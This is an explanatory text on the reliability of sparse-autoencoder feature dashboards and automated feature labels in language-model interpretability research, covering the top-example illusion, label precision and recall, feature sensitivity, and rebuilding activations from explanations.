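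## How far can a reader trust these displays?

A dashboard is a good guide to what activates a feature most strongly. It shows little about the texts on which the feature fails to activate, and automatic labels are often too vague to show when the feature is active. When researchers rebuilt one layer's activations from labels alone, the model did about as badly as if they had replaced that layer's contribution with zeros.

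### Patterns in the strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading top examples can be. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described historical events with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would probably have confidently given the neuron the wrong name.

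Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction for that theme, or uses it at all.

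This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so each collection of sentences forms its own clumps. The sentences farthest out in almost any direction are likely to come from the same clump and share a topic. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

SAE features may be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, since each is inactive on nearly all text and a dashboard marks the exact tokens that activate it. But a list of top examples still comes from a single collection of text and shows only the feature's strongest activations.

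### Sampling across the range

Examples from the whole activation range fix the second problem, because a theme that holds at every strength is less likely to come from a few outliers. However, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean much, while labels based only on top examples were concise but missed much of what activated the feature.

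EleutherAI, an AI research group, measured this trade-off by having a language model use the labels to decide which features were active on a token. The model identified 42% of the active features with whole-range labels and 34% with top-example labels. A combined score that also accounts for false alarms was 0.24 in both cases, so the whole-range labels probably caused more false alarms.

People can read weak activations to some extent without any label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at sets of five passages, four that activated a feature at similar strength and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. Across 56 features of a small model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored below 30%, close to guessing, on one feature in seven.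 They were specialists judging SAEs they had trained, so newcomers might do worse, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in much the same order.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time. If most features marked only whether one concept was present, the passages should have been indistinguishable. For many features, then, the strongest examples at the top of the page differ from the weaker ones further down.

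### Precision and recall of a label

A label can fit every example on the page and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work by Bills and colleagues that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high automated score for this feature, although it also fits bus stops and full stops. Two quantities separate the label's strengths from its weaknesses:

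$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tokens where the label fits and the feature is active}}{\text{all tokens where the label fits}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{tokens where the label fits and the feature is active}}{\text{all tokens where the feature is active}}$$

In this invented sample, the feature also responds to "can't quit":

| Text up to the token | Feature active | "stop" fits | "stop after a negation" fits |
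|---|---|---|---|
| I can't stop | yes | yes | yes |
| please don't stop | yes | yes | yes |
| we don't stop | yes | yes | yes |
| you can't quit | yes | no | no |
| the next bus stop | no | yes | no |
| she had to stop | no | yes | no |
| a full stop | no | yes | no |
| they ran and ran | no | no | no |

The label "stop" fits six tokens, and the feature is active on three of them, so the label's precision is 50%. The feature is active on four tokens in total, and the label fits three of them, so its recall is 75%. The narrower label has the same recall and 100% precision.

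Dashboards favour labels with high recall, even if their precision is low, because they mostly show text that activates the feature. Automated scores often have the same bias, even when they include inactive text. For example, if a feature labelled "stop" is active on 100 of the word's 1,000 occurrences in a million tokens, and nowhere else, the label has 100% recall and 10% precision. A test might use 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages of 32 tokens that don't. Only about 3% of the random passages would contain "stop", so the label would produce one or two false alarms, and its measured precision would be about 97%.

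Checking precision properly requires a lot of text, which takes a lot of compute when a large language model has to judge each passage. Gao and colleagues therefore used explanations made of short word patterns with gaps, which take little compute to check. The pattern for one feature had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, while the pattern for another had 6% and 5%. They expect overly broad labels to become a bigger problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

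The most recent evidence, from Delisle and Tan, shows that the score a feature description gets depends on which inactive text it is tested against. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and another used it to predict whether the feature was active in short excerpts. Delisle and Tan scored the predictions by how often an active excerpt ranked above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For randomly chosen features in eight models, the average was between 0.70 and 0.83 when the inactive excerpts were random, but between 0.64 and 0.71 when they activated a similar feature. The descriptions often identify the right general area but are much less useful for distinguishing a feature from similar ones.

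Results were worse for the features ranked most important, many of which do not recur when the SAE is retrained. In GPT-2, these features scored 0.47 when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small tested them, and 0.67 when the two models swapped roles. A low score can therefore be due to the labelling model as well as the feature.

### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

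Even a perfect description of the examples can't show how often similar text fails to activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by having GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts in the style of a feature's activating examples. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. They left automatic labels out of the prompt because, in early trials, the labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

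In a test of a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the choice of new texts does not explain the failures.

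Only 6% of these well-scored features did this badly, which is reassuring for ordinary browsing. However, Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their examples. These two groups together made up 79% of the features in SAEs of this width. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, even though wider SAEs usually reconstruct activations better.

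### What a dashboard omits

Dashboards show an SAE's features but not its error term. If an SAE has no feature for sarcasm, information about sarcasm may remain only in the error term, where the model can still use it. Someone who searches every dashboard for sarcasm will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it. A splicing score doesn't show which concepts the dashboards are missing.

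Dashboards also describe features one at a time, so they can miss effects that features have together. Suppose two features both support the answer "Paris", which has a probability of 99% with both present, 97% with either one alone and 10% with neither. Removing one feature raises the loss by only 0.02 nats, so each looks unimportant on its own page, but removing both raises it by 2.3 nats. Real cases involve far more than two features. In the feature-circuit experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 10,700 to 31,100 features changed activation when the experimenters swapped a prompt for an altered version.

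Everything on the page that is computed from text depends on which text the software sampled. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active. The share fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that looks dead on one site may therefore work normally on other text, and a feature that looks specific may also activate on kinds of text missing from the sample. Paulo and colleagues also showed their labelling model excerpts of only 32 tokens, and expected it to miss features that depend on longer passages.

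### Rebuilding activations from explanations

If explanations captured what features do, one could throw away the SAE's encoder and work out the feature activations from the explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this at EleutherAI, which turned the quality of explanations into a loss that one can compare with splicing. They used Pythia-160M and trained a transcoder on the MLP of its sixth layer, with 32,768 features, of which 32 were active per token. The test had five steps:

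1. Have a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts that activate it.
2. Give Llama 3 8B one explanation and a new text, and ask for a number that indicates how strongly the feature is active on the last token.
3. Average the possible answers, weighted by the probability that Llama gives to each.
4. Rescale the predictions so that, for each feature, they are distributed like its real activations.
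5. Keep the 32 largest predictions, decode them, put the result in place of the MLP's output, and measure the loss.

For 10,000 texts, this took 327 million predictions. The unmodified model had a loss of 3.19 nats on these texts. Paulo and Belrose compared the damage with earlier checkpoints of the same model, saved partway through its training:

| What replaces the MLP's output | Share of training data at which the model had a similar loss |
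|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real feature activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Zeros | About the same as with predicted activations |
| Predicted activations without the rescaling in step 4 | Barely trained |

They also replaced only some of the activations with predictions made from the explanations. For the best-explained features, this worked only slightly better than setting them to zero, and for randomly chosen features it worked worse. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

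False alarms are the main reason. On an average token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are inactive. Llama correctly identified about 80% of the inactive features, but it wrongly predicted that the other 6,500 or so were active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave over 300 false alarms. The rescaling removes most of the false alarms, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

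The comparison with zeros may be a little harsh, because the rescaling has very little data to work with. With 32 of 32,768 features active at a time, each feature is active on average only about ten times in 10,000 tokens. The predictions did beat zeros when Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to the real activations on the test texts themselves. In a similar, earlier test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues' word patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent words would, though that is a weak baseline.

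EleutherAI tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could use feature labels to predict which features of a Gemma 2 9B SAE were active. The SAE had 131,000 features, with about 50 active per token, so correctly dismissing 90% of the inactive ones still left about 13,000 false positives. Llama was also overconfident: it was more than 99.9% sure about some 170 features per token, but that group contained an active feature only 1% of the time. Predictions of how strongly the active features fired had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values. Using a model almost nine times as large raised the share of active features recognised only from 42% to 44%, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in the labels.

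Much of this failure matters little in ordinary use, because nobody reading a dashboard has to make 131,000 correct judgements per token. The 42% figure does matter, because someone who lists the features active on a token and reads their labels can expect more than half the labels to look wrong for that token, at least to a language model. The strongest activations are easier to recognise, so it makes sense to read those first and to open the examples before relying on a label.

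### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers who defend dashboards can accept most of this. They see a dashboard as a way to suggest what a feature might do, quickly enough to sort through thousands of features, and they then use an experiment to test whether the suggestion is right. For example, the GPT-2 feature seems to complete words beginning with "opt". If it does, removing it should make "imal" less likely after "opt" without affecting words like "lens".

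Such tests sometimes succeed, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that SAE directions can sometimes be used to control a model. Gao and colleagues removed features from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the possible next tokens at 16 positions. The effects were concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the tokens, compared with 60% when they removed a single coordinate of the residual stream. Narrow effects make it easier to state a specific prediction in advance that a test could prove wrong.

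Interventions can also reveal a meaning that the examples hide. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. To score explanations of such effects, they generate text with and without the feature turned up, and ask how much more probable the explanation $z$ becomes to a language model that reads the altered text:

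$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is trivial to explain. The comparison therefore includes only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same KL divergence. Including random directions would also guard against the problem found in BERT, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

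Steering is good evidence of what a feature does once it is active, but weaker evidence of when the feature becomes active, because turning a feature up by hand bypasses the encoder. Someone who wants to use a "harmful request" feature as an alarm could confirm by steering that it makes the model refuse, and still not know how many harmful requests fail to activate it. Finding out requires testing the feature on new requests, preferably from several sources and including some worded quite unlike the displayed examples.
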